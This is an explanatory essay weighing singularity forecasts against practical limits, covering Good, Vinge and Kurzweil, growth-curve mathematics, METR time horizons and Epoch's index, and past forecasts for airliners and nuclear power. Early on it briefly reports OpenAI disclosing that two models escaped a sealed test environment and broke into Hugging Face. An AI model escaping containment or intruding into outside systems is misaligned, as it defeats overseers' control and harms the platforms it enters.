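# Will AI Reach the Singularity, or Will Practical Limits Come First?

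## What do the predictions say, and what would it take for them to come true?

The technological singularity is a predicted point at which machine intelligence drives change so fast that nobody can foresee life beyond it. Most versions of the prediction rest on an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which artificial intelligence (AI) builds better AI, faster each time, until years of AI progress fit into months or less. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) explains that the term comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a function breaks down, usually by going to infinity. Here, the function is the rate of progress.

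Many who doubt the prediction accept that AI will keep improving. They expect some obstacle to keep it to the slower pace of earlier inventions, such as research problems that get harder once the easy ones are solved, shortages of chips or electricity, laboratory experiments that can't be sped up, or offices and governments that take years to change how they work.

The two camps sometimes argue about different events. In July 2026 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Days earlier OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a sealed environment during an internal security test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. ABC News interpreted Altman's remark to mean that AI had reached the point where it can improve itself (*OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity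 has arrived*, 2026).

Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter interpreted him in much the same way and said he was wrong. In the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), they say a singularity requires a system that repeatedly improves itself and whose intelligence exceeds that of humans. They argue that today's AI meets neither condition. Training fixes a model's weights, the billions of internal numbers that determine its output, and using the model does not change them, so the model that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from doing it. Making a smarter model takes another training run, which people start, on data that people have curated. Riemer and Peter also reject the comparison with human intelligence. AI far outdoes people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can manage, and they see no single scale on which to rank the two.

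Gary Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, complained that none of the chief executives using the word "singularity" had defined it, and tried several definitions. If it means technology beyond human control, people can still switch the systems off. If it means humans merging with computers, that has not happened. If it means an intellect beyond the best human in every field, current AI could, by his count, do no more than two of the ten things on a list he wrote for a bet eighteen months earlier.

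Altman had at least described what he meant in *The Gentle Singularity*, a June 2025 essay, which says the singularity "happens bit by bit" as each wonder becomes routine. He called the use of AI to build better AI a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", and conceded that this differs from a system rewriting its own code with no human involved. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems designing and training their own successors, in the strict sense without human help. Riemer and Peter grant that models already generate training data and write some of the software around them. So the two sides largely agree that AI takes part in its own improvement and that people run the process. Shivam, in *AI singularity explained*, called the podcast remark "a claim about a word", which is about right. He also reports that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thinks Altman did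 not believe the threshold had arrived, since Altman had said a month earlier that AI might do a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028.

An intelligence explosion does not require a model to alter its own weights while running, so this part of the Sydney argument is weaker than it seems. A model with fixed weights could design and train a better successor, just as engineers build better computers without rewiring their own brains. It matters more that people still start and steer each round of improvement.

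The dispute resumed in November, after an Anthropic researcher announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, made together with the company's AI model, Claude. According to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026), Musk welcomed everyone to the singularity, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun applied a different test, answering that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions. On one view, no test would help at the time of the crossing. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, compared it to falling into a black hole, where everything looks the same to the person who has just passed the point of no return.

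### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

The argument behind all this is sixty years old. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, expected the first such machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry" and expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones. Good was a statistician, and his central passage, which Marcus quotes in full, comes apart into steps:

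1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones in turn, and the result is an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

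If someone can build the machine, the third step of Good's argument follows, but the fourth needs a further assumption. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10 points better on some scale, that successor designs one 5 points better still, the next gain is 2.5 points, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, as Good supposed, but the total gain never passes 20 points. An explosion happens only if the gains come quickly enough and don't fade out like this. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but the passage offers no other support for this step. It also leaves out the work of turning a design into a machine, which takes chips, power and testing before the new machine can design anything itself.

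Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, adopted Good's loop and gave the singularity its modern meaning. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction author, defined it as the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He argued for its speed by analogy with evolution. Animals can try things out only in the world, so they adapt about as fast as natural selection works. Humans can run trials in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that ran such trials much faster still would outpace us in a similar way. Vinge allowed four routes to the singularity: an AI, a large computer network that "wakes up", close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. His definition is therefore wider than the one Riemer and Peter attribute to him, which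 covers only machines.

Good thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built within the twentieth century. Vinge, reasoning largely from the steady improvement of computer hardware, wrote that he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030, and he kept to those dates in *The Technological Singularity* (2010). Good's date has passed, and about four years remain in Vinge's window.

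Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, brought the idea to the general public in 2005 with *The Singularity Is Near*. The book predicted human-level AI around 2029 and the singularity around 2045, when humans would merge with computers (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). Kurzweil expects people to have multiplied their effective intelligence a billionfold by then. He derives his dates from his "law of accelerating returns", a claim that information technologies improve exponentially, and he keeps both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). Readers disagree about how sudden he expects the singularity to be. Quiroz-Gutierrez describes an unmistakable break, while JLW Newsletter's *Technology & Futures* describes a slow merger and emphasizes the sixteen years between the two dates. That gap fits a slow merger better than a sudden break.

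### Three shapes of growth

A quantity grows exponentially when its growth rate stays constant. Something that doubles every year is 1,024 times as large after ten years, but it never becomes infinite, however long it keeps doubling.

Under hyperbolic growth the rate itself rises as the quantity grows. If the first doubling takes a year, the second six months and the third three months, then infinitely many doublings fit into two years. Logistic growth begins almost like exponential growth and then levels off at a ceiling, which gives the curve the shape of a stretched S. In symbols, with *y* for the quantity, *t* for time, *k* for a constant and *K* for the ceiling:

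- exponential: d*y*/d*t* = *ky*
- hyperbolic: d*y*/d*t* = *ky*², which reaches infinity at *t* = 1/(*ky*₀), where *y*₀ is the starting value
- logistic: d*y*/d*t* = *ky*(1 − *y*/*K*)

Of these, only the hyperbolic curve has a singularity in the mathematical sense, meaning that it reaches infinity at a finite date. Nothing in the world becomes infinite, so Pedersen, in a half-joking blog post called *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, sensibly treats that date as the point where the model breaks down, because either something qualitatively new happens or the growth levels off.

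Altman's essay describes a "long arc of exponential technological progress". An exponential curve is smooth and has no special date on it, so his "gentle singularity" is not a singularity in the mathematical sense. The change could still be enormous. The economics writer Noah Smith points out on his blog, Noahpinion, that in about three years AI went from failing at simple addition to solving problems that had defeated every human mathematician, and that nobody counts this as an intelligence explosion.

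### Four claims in one

Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, breaks the outlook of those who expect a singularity soon into three beliefs: that AI will improve itself, that superintelligence will quickly follow, and that the world will change radically soon afterwards. It helps to divide the last of these again, because discovering something and putting it to use are different jobs. The full prediction then makes four claims:

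1. AI automates AI research.
2. AI capability then runs away.
3. Science and technology accelerate.
4. The economy and the physical world are transformed.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, describes all of this happening within a few years. But if one of these claims comes true, that doesn't guarantee the next one will.

AI research would be fully automated when a developer trained a better model than its last without any person choosing the experiments, writing the code or judging the results. *The five most important debates in AI right now* (Lee and Thompson, 2026) also defines recursive self-improvement by the absence of human intervention. A high share of AI-written code falls short of that, because the work people still do may be the bottleneck that limits the pace of the whole project. If AI made nine tenths of a project's work instantaneous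 and the rest took as long as before, the project would run only ten times as fast.

Even complete automation would not guarantee a runaway. The gains could shrink from one generation to the next, as in the 10, 5, 2.5 series, or the automated researchers could be held up waiting for chips to run their experiments. Smith thinks the outcome depends on whether ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. In a runaway, progress would keep accelerating on a measure fixed beforehand, so that an advance that once took a year would take six months, and the next equal advance three. One large jump followed by steady progress at the new speed would not qualify. Altman suggests a rougher sign, a decade's worth of research done in a year or a month.

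Even if that happens, science as a whole might not speed up, because the runaway might be limited to work where a computer can check the answer. Smith quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who argues that AI overtakes the best humans wherever it can practise thousands of times against checkable answers, and that AI research is work of that sort. Medicine mostly isn't, because cells grow at their own speed and a drug trial has to wait to see whether patients get better. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, nevertheless expects AI to fit fifty to a hundred years of biological progress into five or ten. The strongest evidence would be new treatments passing trials and new materials working in products at several times the earlier rate, year after year. A surge in papers or proofs would be weaker evidence, since AI can write those without any laboratory work.

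Finally, discoveries have to reach people. Steam and electricity are general-purpose technologies, meaning that most of the economy uses them and they prompt further inventions. Williams notes that such technologies took decades to change how people live. Vinge thought that technical progress without superhuman minds would bring a glut of riches, "never properly absorbed". If AI did transform the economy, the plainest sign would be explosive growth, with world output growing by about 30% a year or more, roughly ten times the recent rate. At 30% a year, output doubles in under three years, compared with about 23 years at 3%. A more physical sign, from Altman's essay, would be robots that dig the minerals, drive the trucks and run the factories to make more robots.

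The full prediction requires all four claims to be true, so small doubts about each one add up. A person who gives the first claim an 80% chance, and each later one 80% if those before it hold, gives the full prediction about a 41% chance. The later changes could also happen without an explosion. Smith expects AI to pass humans in most fields within a fairly small number of years if progress continues at its present steady pace.

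### Limits that cap and limits that delay

People who reject the full prediction disagree about where it fails. Some deny that a runaway would start, and Smith summarises two of their arguments. The technologist Ramez Naam holds that each increase in AI capability speeds up research by less than the last and requires exponentially more computing power and money. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas have an economic model which suggests that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Others could accept that a runaway starts but expect it to stall after a few rounds, once the software has got all it can from existing chips. Vinge himself described an earlier stall, in which hardware stops improving because nobody can automate the increasingly complex work of designing it. He thought this would look like a golden age but would also be the end of progress.

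Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who describe AI as a normal technology, expect even very capable systems to change the world slowly. Williams leans towards the sceptics but thinks their best arguments challenge the predicted speed and scale of change and not its direction.

People might also choose to stop developing AI. Shivam reports that in July 2026 more than 1,100 researchers at leading AI companies asked governments to prepare ways of slowing AI development in case that becomes necessary. Vinge did not think bans would work. He argued that each advance in automation brings such a large advantage that a country that bans one only ensures that someone else gets it first. Smith is a little more hopeful in Noahpinion. He believes that frightened governments could arrange a slowdown, though never a complete halt.

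The strength of each objection depends on whether the limit would cap AI or only delay it. A cap is the ceiling in the logistic curve, and AI would never pass it. As an example of a delay, Smith estimates that halving the pace of AI progress would shift an intelligence explosion from 2032 to about 2037, or from 2028 to 2030. A chip shortage is also a delay if new factories will end it. Diminishing returns could be a delay, if each advance takes longer than the last but there is always another, or a cap, if the gains shrink towards a fixed total.

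A delay can still make part of the prediction false, because a runaway and explosive growth are fast by definition. If every new generation of AI had to wait five years for power stations, machines might eventually surpass people at everything without an intelligence explosion. The claim that AI will automate AI research doesn't specify a speed, so it could still come true despite the delay. Vinge's forecast of superhuman intelligence could too, though not by his date of 2030.

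## What can a rising curve tell us about where it ends?

Most forecasts of a singularity begin by extending a rising curve. The equation used to extend it determines whether the curve reaches infinity, climbs forever or flattens out, and very different equations can fit the same data points.

The hyperbolic equation given earlier squares the quantity, but growth can reach infinity with a much weaker dependence on size. A more general form is

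d*x*/d*t* = *kx*^(1+*e*)

where *x* is the quantity, *k* is a positive constant and *e* sets how strongly growth responds to size. Dividing both sides by *x* gives the growth rate, *kx*^*e*. If *e* is zero, the rate is always *k* and the growth is exponential. If *e* is above zero, the rate rises as *x* rises. Starting from a value *x*₀, the solution is

*x*(*t*) = (*x*₀^(−*e*) − *ekt*)^(−1/*e*)

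The bracket shrinks steadily and reaches zero at *t* = 1/(*ekx*₀^*e*), and there *x* becomes infinite.

Counting doublings makes it easier to see why. Each doubling takes 2^(−*e*) times as long as the one before, so if *e* is 1, it takes half as long. If *e* is only 0.1, each doubling takes 93% as long as the last, which hardly looks like acceleration, yet infinitely many doublings still fit into about fifteen times the length of the first. The doublings all take the same time only if *e* is exactly zero, which is why an exponential never reaches infinity in a finite time.

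Ceilings are just as hard to spot from early data. Here are three quantities that start at 1 and at first double about once a year. One has no ceiling and the other two follow logistic curves.

| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 10,000 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 31.9 | 31.0 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 929 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 7,662 | 970 |

After five years the three differ by about 3%, which ordinary measurement error would hide. METR, a research group in Berkeley that tests AI models, gives this as a reason for not fitting a logistic curve to its own data. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that small differences in the early points would produce wildly different ceilings. METR also sees no sign of a slowdown so far, but the table shows that this rules out little. Knowing what would cause the ceiling helps more. The number of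 fruit flies in a milk bottle follows a logistic curve, for example, and the bottle's limited food and space roughly explain why.

### Friday, 13 November 2026

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) made the best-known prediction of when a quantity would become infinite. In *Doomsday*, published in *Science*, they calculated that the human population would become infinite last month, on 13 November 2026, give or take five and a half years.

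They reasoned that in most species a larger population means more competition for food, so growth slows. People can talk to each other and cooperate, so a larger population might become better at keeping its members alive. They therefore let the growth rate rise with population and fitted the resulting equation to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. In the notation above, *e* came out at about 1.01, almost exactly the case where growth depends on the square of the population. The result was

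*N* = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

where *N* is the number of people and *t* is the year. The formula typically missed the estimates by about 7%, which is impressive for two thousand years of history and three fitted constants. The paper adds that Napoleon, with the population figures of his day, could have predicted the date to within 30 years, and Charlemagne to within 300.

The formula gives 2.8 billion people for 1960, when about 3 billion were alive, and 6.9 billion for 2000, when there were just over 6 billion. For 2020 it gives 27 billion, but the world had just under 8 billion. Moving doomsday to the latest date within the stated error, in 2032, would still give about 15 billion for 2020 if the other constants stayed the same. Roughly 8.3 billion people were alive on the predicted doomsday.

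The population stayed close to the forecast even as its growth rate fell behind what the formula required. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that in 1994, halfway to doomsday, the population was ahead of the forecast. The formula requires growth of about 1.5% a year in 1960, 3% in 1994 and 14% in 2020. Actual growth peaked at a little over 2% in the 1960s and then fell, and by 1994 it was about half of what the formula required. The total stayed close to the curve for decades only because the population had started slightly above it.

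Women had about five children each on average in the early 1960s and now have fewer than two and a half. Family size fell because fewer children die, girls stay at school longer, contraception is easier to get, and children cost more to raise in a city than on a farm. For most of history, better technology meant more food, and more food meant more surviving children, who grew up to improve the technology further. Once prosperity led parents to have smaller families, technology kept improving but no longer made the population grow faster. Data from before 1958 could not have revealed this change because it hadn't happened yet.

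Von Foerster and colleagues did not expect the population to become infinite. They wanted governments to bring the average family down to just above two children, and the world has come close to that, largely through parents' own choices. They also ran their formula backwards, for fun, and it gave a population of one about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. The formula fitted the middle of its range well but gave absurd results when extended far in either direction.

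### Kurzweil's chain of S-curves

In his 2001 essay "The Law of Accelerating Returns," Ray Kurzweil accepts that every technology follows an S-curve and levels off as engineers use up the potential of the idea. But he argues that by then the old technology has provided the tools and the incentive to develop a successor with a higher ceiling. Each successor starts its own S-curve, and in his view the series adds up to one long exponential.

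Kurzweil's main example is the amount of computing a dollar buys. Over the twentieth century, computing moved from electromechanical machines to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, and computing per dollar kept rising through each change. By Kurzweil's figures, it doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. So he thinks the growth rate itself grows exponentially. Even that kind of curve never becomes infinite, so Kurzweil chose a threshold to date the singularity. He settled on 2045 because he expects the machine intelligence created that year to be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence at the time he wrote.

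Five successive technologies are decent evidence that a successor can appear when one is needed. They don't guarantee a sixth, because the equation for one S-curve doesn't imply that another will follow. Someone has to invent the next technology before progress stalls.

Kurzweil also extended the pattern to the history of life, charting milestones such as the first cells, the first tools, writing and the computer, with ever shorter gaps between them. The physicist Theodore Modis, who had compiled similar milestones from thirteen lists in a 2002 paper, became one of his sharpest critics. In *The Singularity Myth* (2006) and other papers, Modis complained of a lack of scientific rigour, starting with the data. There is no objective way to decide what counts as a milestone. An author in 2000 might list the transistor and the internet separately but treat a hundred thousand years of stone tools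 as one event, so the shrinking gaps could reflect only how much detail the author knows about each period.

Modis also objected that Kurzweil had mistaken the early part of a logistic curve for an exponential. He had fitted both curves to his own milestones and preferred the logistic, on which the fastest change in history comes at around the present and change slows from then on. In a 2021 article he added that the exponential trend implied about five new milestones in the previous twenty years, but that he could find none as important as the transistor or the discovery of DNA's structure.

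The complaint about data is a good one, but it also weakens Modis's logistic, which he fitted to the same subjective list. Its ceiling is only as reliable as the choice of points near the bend. He also concluded from the fit that the universe is roughly halfway through its life, a large claim to base on 28 events. His count of missing milestones ended before ChatGPT came out, and Kurzweil could count milestones differently.

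### Roodman's world economy

David Roodman, a researcher then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, made a more careful attempt in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). He used estimates of world economic output since 10,000 BCE and an equation, similar to the general form above, in which growth can speed up as the economy gets larger. Unlike von Foerster and colleagues, he included chance in the equation, because wars, plagues and lucky inventions shift output from its expected path and each shift affects everything that follows. He then found the settings that made the actual history most probable and used them to generate many possible futures.

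Output became infinite in nearly all of those futures, with a median date of 2047. The model fitted the past well. Most historical figures fell near the middle of the range it predicted from earlier figures.

Roodman did not conclude that the economy would explode in 2047, noting that infinite output contradicts physics and that income per person in the leading economies has grown at a fairly steady rate for two centuries, whereas hyperbolic growth keeps speeding up. When he added natural resources that the economy could use up, his model produced a collapse instead of an explosion. He took this as a sign that the human system is unstable over the long run and could go sharply up or down. He also thought it would be a mistake to dismiss the infinities, and he considered AI the most likely cause of another acceleration, if one came.

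Roodman's twelve thousand years of data come mostly from the period when more output meant more people, and more people meant more ideas. Falling birth rates broke that loop. In a 2019 essay he labelled "very speculative" (SSC Podcast, 2019), the blogger Scott Alexander suggested that AI could repair it, because a rich society could then buy more researchers without waiting for parents to raise them. If he is right, the old curve might become relevant again, but the case for it would rest on what AI can do rather than on how well the curve fits the distant past.

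### How METR measures AI

Most recent forecasts about AI rely on METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on a set of computer tasks. It then runs an AI model six times on each task and uses software to score the results. Models succeed often on short tasks and rarely on long ones, and METR fits a curve relating the chance of success to task length. The model's 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve passes 50%.

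A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person about two hours, and the AI usually finishes them much faster. Its even chance of success is an average across those tasks. When METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at a little over two hours, the model always solved about a third of the tasks of around that length, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The first five rows below come from revised figures, based on 228 tasks, that METR (2026) published in January. The value for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

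| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

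Claude Mythos Preview, which METR tested in March 2026 and added to its chart in May, reached at least 16 hours. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on its existing tasks. To find the point where a model starts failing, METR needs plenty of tasks that are too hard for the model, and it had nearly run out of them. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the times for the rest.

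People quote different doubling times from this chart because they measure from different years. The horizon doubled about every 196 days from 2019 onwards, every 131 days from 2023, and every 89 days from 2024. The choice of tasks also matters, as the figure since 2024 was 109 days with METR's previous set.

How long the faster progress that began in 2024 will last depends partly on what caused it. An essay from early 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, attributes the speedup to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems repeatedly and a score rewards its successes. Companies had used little computing power for this kind of training before, so they could increase the amount quickly. Once it takes up a large share of their computing power, they can increase it only as fast as the total grows. The essay therefore forecasts a return to seven-month doublings in 2026 or 2027. If that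 slowdown doesn't happen, it would suggest that some part of this explanation is wrong.

Others expect the curve to steepen. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd reports a common argument that an AI that has learned to plan and correct its mistakes over several weeks should be able to do so over several months. One reader replied that junior programmers who can finish a feature in a few weeks aren't necessarily ready to run a project for years. If the original argument is right, the horizon could even become infinite, but that would only mean that the length of a task no longer made it harder for AI than for people, not that AI had become infinitely intelligent.

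### From two working days to a work-year

Sixteen hours is two working days. A work-year is about 2,000 hours, which is 125 times as long, or almost exactly seven doublings. Starting in March 2026, seven doublings at four months each would take about 28 months and finish in July 2028. At seven months each, they would take 49 months and finish in April 2030. At 89 days each, they would finish before the end of 2027.

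The calculation assumes that the doubling time stays constant, which the data can't establish. Suppose *e* is 0.1, so each doubling takes 7% less time than the last, and the next one takes four months. Seven doublings would then take 23 months instead of 28, and the horizon would become infinite after about five years. METR would have to detect that 7% change to distinguish this curve from an exponential, but its interval for a single model runs from 5 hours to 66. Or suppose some obstacle will keep the horizon from passing 2,000 hours. On a logistic curve with that ceiling, growth at 16 hours would be less than 1% slower than with no ceiling.

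METR compared different curve shapes for models released up to March 2025, and an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. The chart therefore doesn't show hyperbolic growth, though it doesn't rule out a mild form of it in future.

The starting point is also uncertain, but this affects the forecast less. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human times. A consistent error as large as the differences between individual people would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3. That equals 1.2 doublings and would shift the 2028 date by about five months. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all models equally moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. METR may have given its hardest tasks to its best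 people, which would change the slope, but ErnestScribbler could not test for this. Choices in the analysis matter less. METR (2026) calculated in March that treating every task over eight hours as an eight-hour task would lower the 50% horizon by 10 to 15%.

It's less clear that a doubling means the same thing all along the scale. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) uses results from 26 models to check how hard tasks of different lengths are for AI. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are barely harder. So going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both multiply the horizon by ten. GPT-4's successors crossed the easier range in 2023 and 2024, which probably made progress then look faster than it was. This doesn't explain the later gains. The horizon rose from 1 hour in February 2025 to 12 hours a year later,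 which is a doubling about every three months, although the uncertainty about Opus 4.6 would allow anything from two months to five.

A 50% success rate is also a low standard for a year's work. Todd says Opus 4.6 achieves 80% success only on tasks of up to about one hour. Going from one hour to 2,000 hours, roughly a year's work, takes eleven doublings, which would end in late 2029 if each took four months and in mid-2032 if each took seven.

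### Epoch's index

The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from 37 benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). This second measure does not use human task times. GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, o1 scored 142 in December 2024, and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. GPT-6 Astra reached 167 in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

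This index also sped up in early 2024, to nearly twice its earlier pace. Since then it has risen by about 14 points a year, and the 17 points between GPT-5 and Astra took thirteen months. If the index were following a hyperbola, its pace would have kept increasing. So far it looks more like the ECI sped up once and then rose steadily at the new pace.

Individual companies can depart from the trend. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, on Anthropic's own version of the index, Mythos Preview appeared to represent six months of progress in two, and that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Todd lists a burst of extra computing power and simple catching-up as the most likely explanations for the Mythos jump.

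ECI scores can rise linearly while time horizons grow exponentially, because an ECI point has no fixed meaning outside the index. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the ECI score rose by 24 points and the time horizon doubled about six times, or roughly once for every four points. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every three and a half months, in line with METR's recent figures. Disagreements about whether AI progress is linear or exponential are often about which measure to use.

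### Real work

By the same conversion, Astra's score would correspond to a horizon of around 64 hours. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such extrapolations are badly misleading, because companies now have records of how AI does on their own work and the results are far lower.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November, gives the clearest figures. In October, the company's AI agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That implies a 50% horizon of perhaps two or three hours, whereas in the spring METR had estimated Mythos Preview's at 16 hours or more. METR has always warned of a gap like this. Its tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions, and the people it times are new to the work, as a freelancer would be. Real research depends on knowledge of the project, and often nobody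 can say exactly what a good result looks like.

A lower starting point only delays the date when agents can handle work-year tasks, so Naam's more important claim is that the real curve is also less steep. He finds that the length of task OpenAI's agents could handle at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend implies. Growth looks faster at lower success rates. In March the agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks, and by October they completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks. Because they did better on tasks twice as long, the length of task they could handle at that level of reliability doubled in less than seven months. That is roughly METR's long-run pace or somewhat faster, and it was measured on messy work, but it covers only seven months at one company.

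METR has since made its own tests longer and less tidy. On 20 November it released an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new set includes tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and exponential improvement continues where software can check the answer. Models did worse on tasks that call for judgment. METR asked them to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

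This fits Patel's argument about checkable answers, because nobody can quickly score a choice of research direction when the results may take years. An AI could therefore reach a 2,000-hour horizon on checkable programming tasks while people still decided what was worth programming.

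## What stopped earlier technologies from living up to their forecasts?

A technology's early progress seldom shows where it will level off, but some technologies are old enough to have levelled off already. Airliners, nuclear power, crewed spaceflight and computer processors all improved quickly, and well-informed people expected that to continue.

### Airliners

The Boeing 707, which entered service in 1958, cruised at 550 to 600 miles per hour. A Boeing 787 cruises at about 560 today. In the 1960s almost nobody in the industry expected airliners to stop getting faster. Boeing put the cockpit of its 747 on an upper deck so that the nose could open for cargo, because it thought supersonic airliners would soon take the passengers. The makers of Concorde, an Anglo-French airliner that flew at twice the speed of sound, predicted a market for 350. They built 20, including prototypes, and only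 the British and French state airlines bought any.

Military aircraft kept getting faster for a while longer. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a survey of sudden jumps in technology, calculates that the airspeed record rose by about 16 mph a year until 1956 and about 129 mph a year from then until its data end in 1976. That year an American SR-71 spy plane reached 2,193 mph, which is still the record. If the record had kept rising at 129 mph a year, it would now be around 8,600 mph.

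Drag explains most of the trouble with Concorde. In level flight, an aircraft's engines have to push as hard as the air pulls back. Well below the speed of sound, a large jet gets 17 or 18 pounds of lift for every pound of drag. Close to the speed of sound, shock waves form around the aircraft, and the energy in them comes from its fuel. Concorde got only about 7 pounds of lift per pound of drag at cruising speed, so each tonne of aircraft needed about two and a half times as much thrust as a slower jet. Its engines were very efficient at that speed, which made up for some of the extra drag. But its narrow body held only about 100 passengers, and it burned roughly three times as much fuel per passenger as a 747.

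The price of oil quadrupled in the winter of 1973–74, two years before Concorde carried its first paying passengers. The United States had already banned civil supersonic flight over land because of the sonic boom, which left mainly ocean routes. When the prototype first flew, sixteen airlines held options on 74 Concordes, but nearly all of them let the options lapse. The British and French governments had estimated the programme's cost at £70 million in 1962, and it passed £1.5 billion. British Airways eventually made money on its Concordes, partly because it had paid very little for them. After a crash near Paris killed 113 people in 2000, passenger numbers never fully recovered, and British Airways and Air France retired their fleets in 2003. An American company, Boom, hopes to have a supersonic airliner in service around 2029.

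Most travellers preferred cheaper tickets to saving three or four hours on an Atlantic crossing, and manufacturers designed airliners to suit that preference. New airliners in 2019 burned about two-fifths less fuel per passenger than new ones in 1970. Airlines carried about 300 million passengers in 1970 and now carry nearly 5 billion a year.

### Nuclear power

In 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told a gathering of science writers that their children would have electricity "too cheap to meter". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission historian's *Too Cheap to Meter* notes that he repeated the prediction on the radio a few days later when reporters asked him about ordinary atomic power. Defenders of the industry later claimed he had meant nuclear fusion, on which Strauss's commission had a secret programme, but the study finds nothing in his papers to support this.

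The phrase embarrassed electricity companies even then. The president of a Cleveland utility called it a myth because fuel made up only a small part of a customer's bill. Even if fuel had been free, customers would still have had to pay for the power station and the wires.

Official forecasts were more cautious than Strauss's but still far too high. In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission expected the United States to have between 825 and 1,500 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000. A gigawatt is roughly the output of one large reactor. The country had 99 gigawatts in 1994, according to Gielecki and Hewlett's *Commercial Nuclear Electric Power in the United States*. In 1974 the International Atomic Energy Agency forecast 4,500 gigawatts for the whole world, but the total was 343 in the late 1990s, according to edie's *nuclear power no longer competitive*.

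Forecasters did worse as the nuclear boom went on. An IAEA table lists successive forecasts of American nuclear capacity in 1980, which rose from 40 gigawatts in 1962 to 151 in 1971, then fell to 102 in 1974. Actual capacity was about 52 gigawatts, so the 1962 forecast, made before the boom began, was the closest.

The high forecasts for nuclear power assumed that Americans' electricity use would keep growing at its usual rate. According to Invention & Technology's *Nuclear Power*, the country's generating capacity more than quadrupled between 1955 and 1975, and utilities ordered an average of 23 reactors a year from 1965 to 1973. Demand then grew more slowly, and utilities cancelled many of the orders. By 1994, they had completed none of the reactors ordered after 1973.

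Reactors also became more expensive. Farmer and Lafond (2015) estimate in *How predictable is technological progress?* that the cost of nuclear electricity in America doubled or tripled over the decades when other new technologies got cheaper. They add that for several decades, American forecasts of nuclear costs were about a third of the actual costs.

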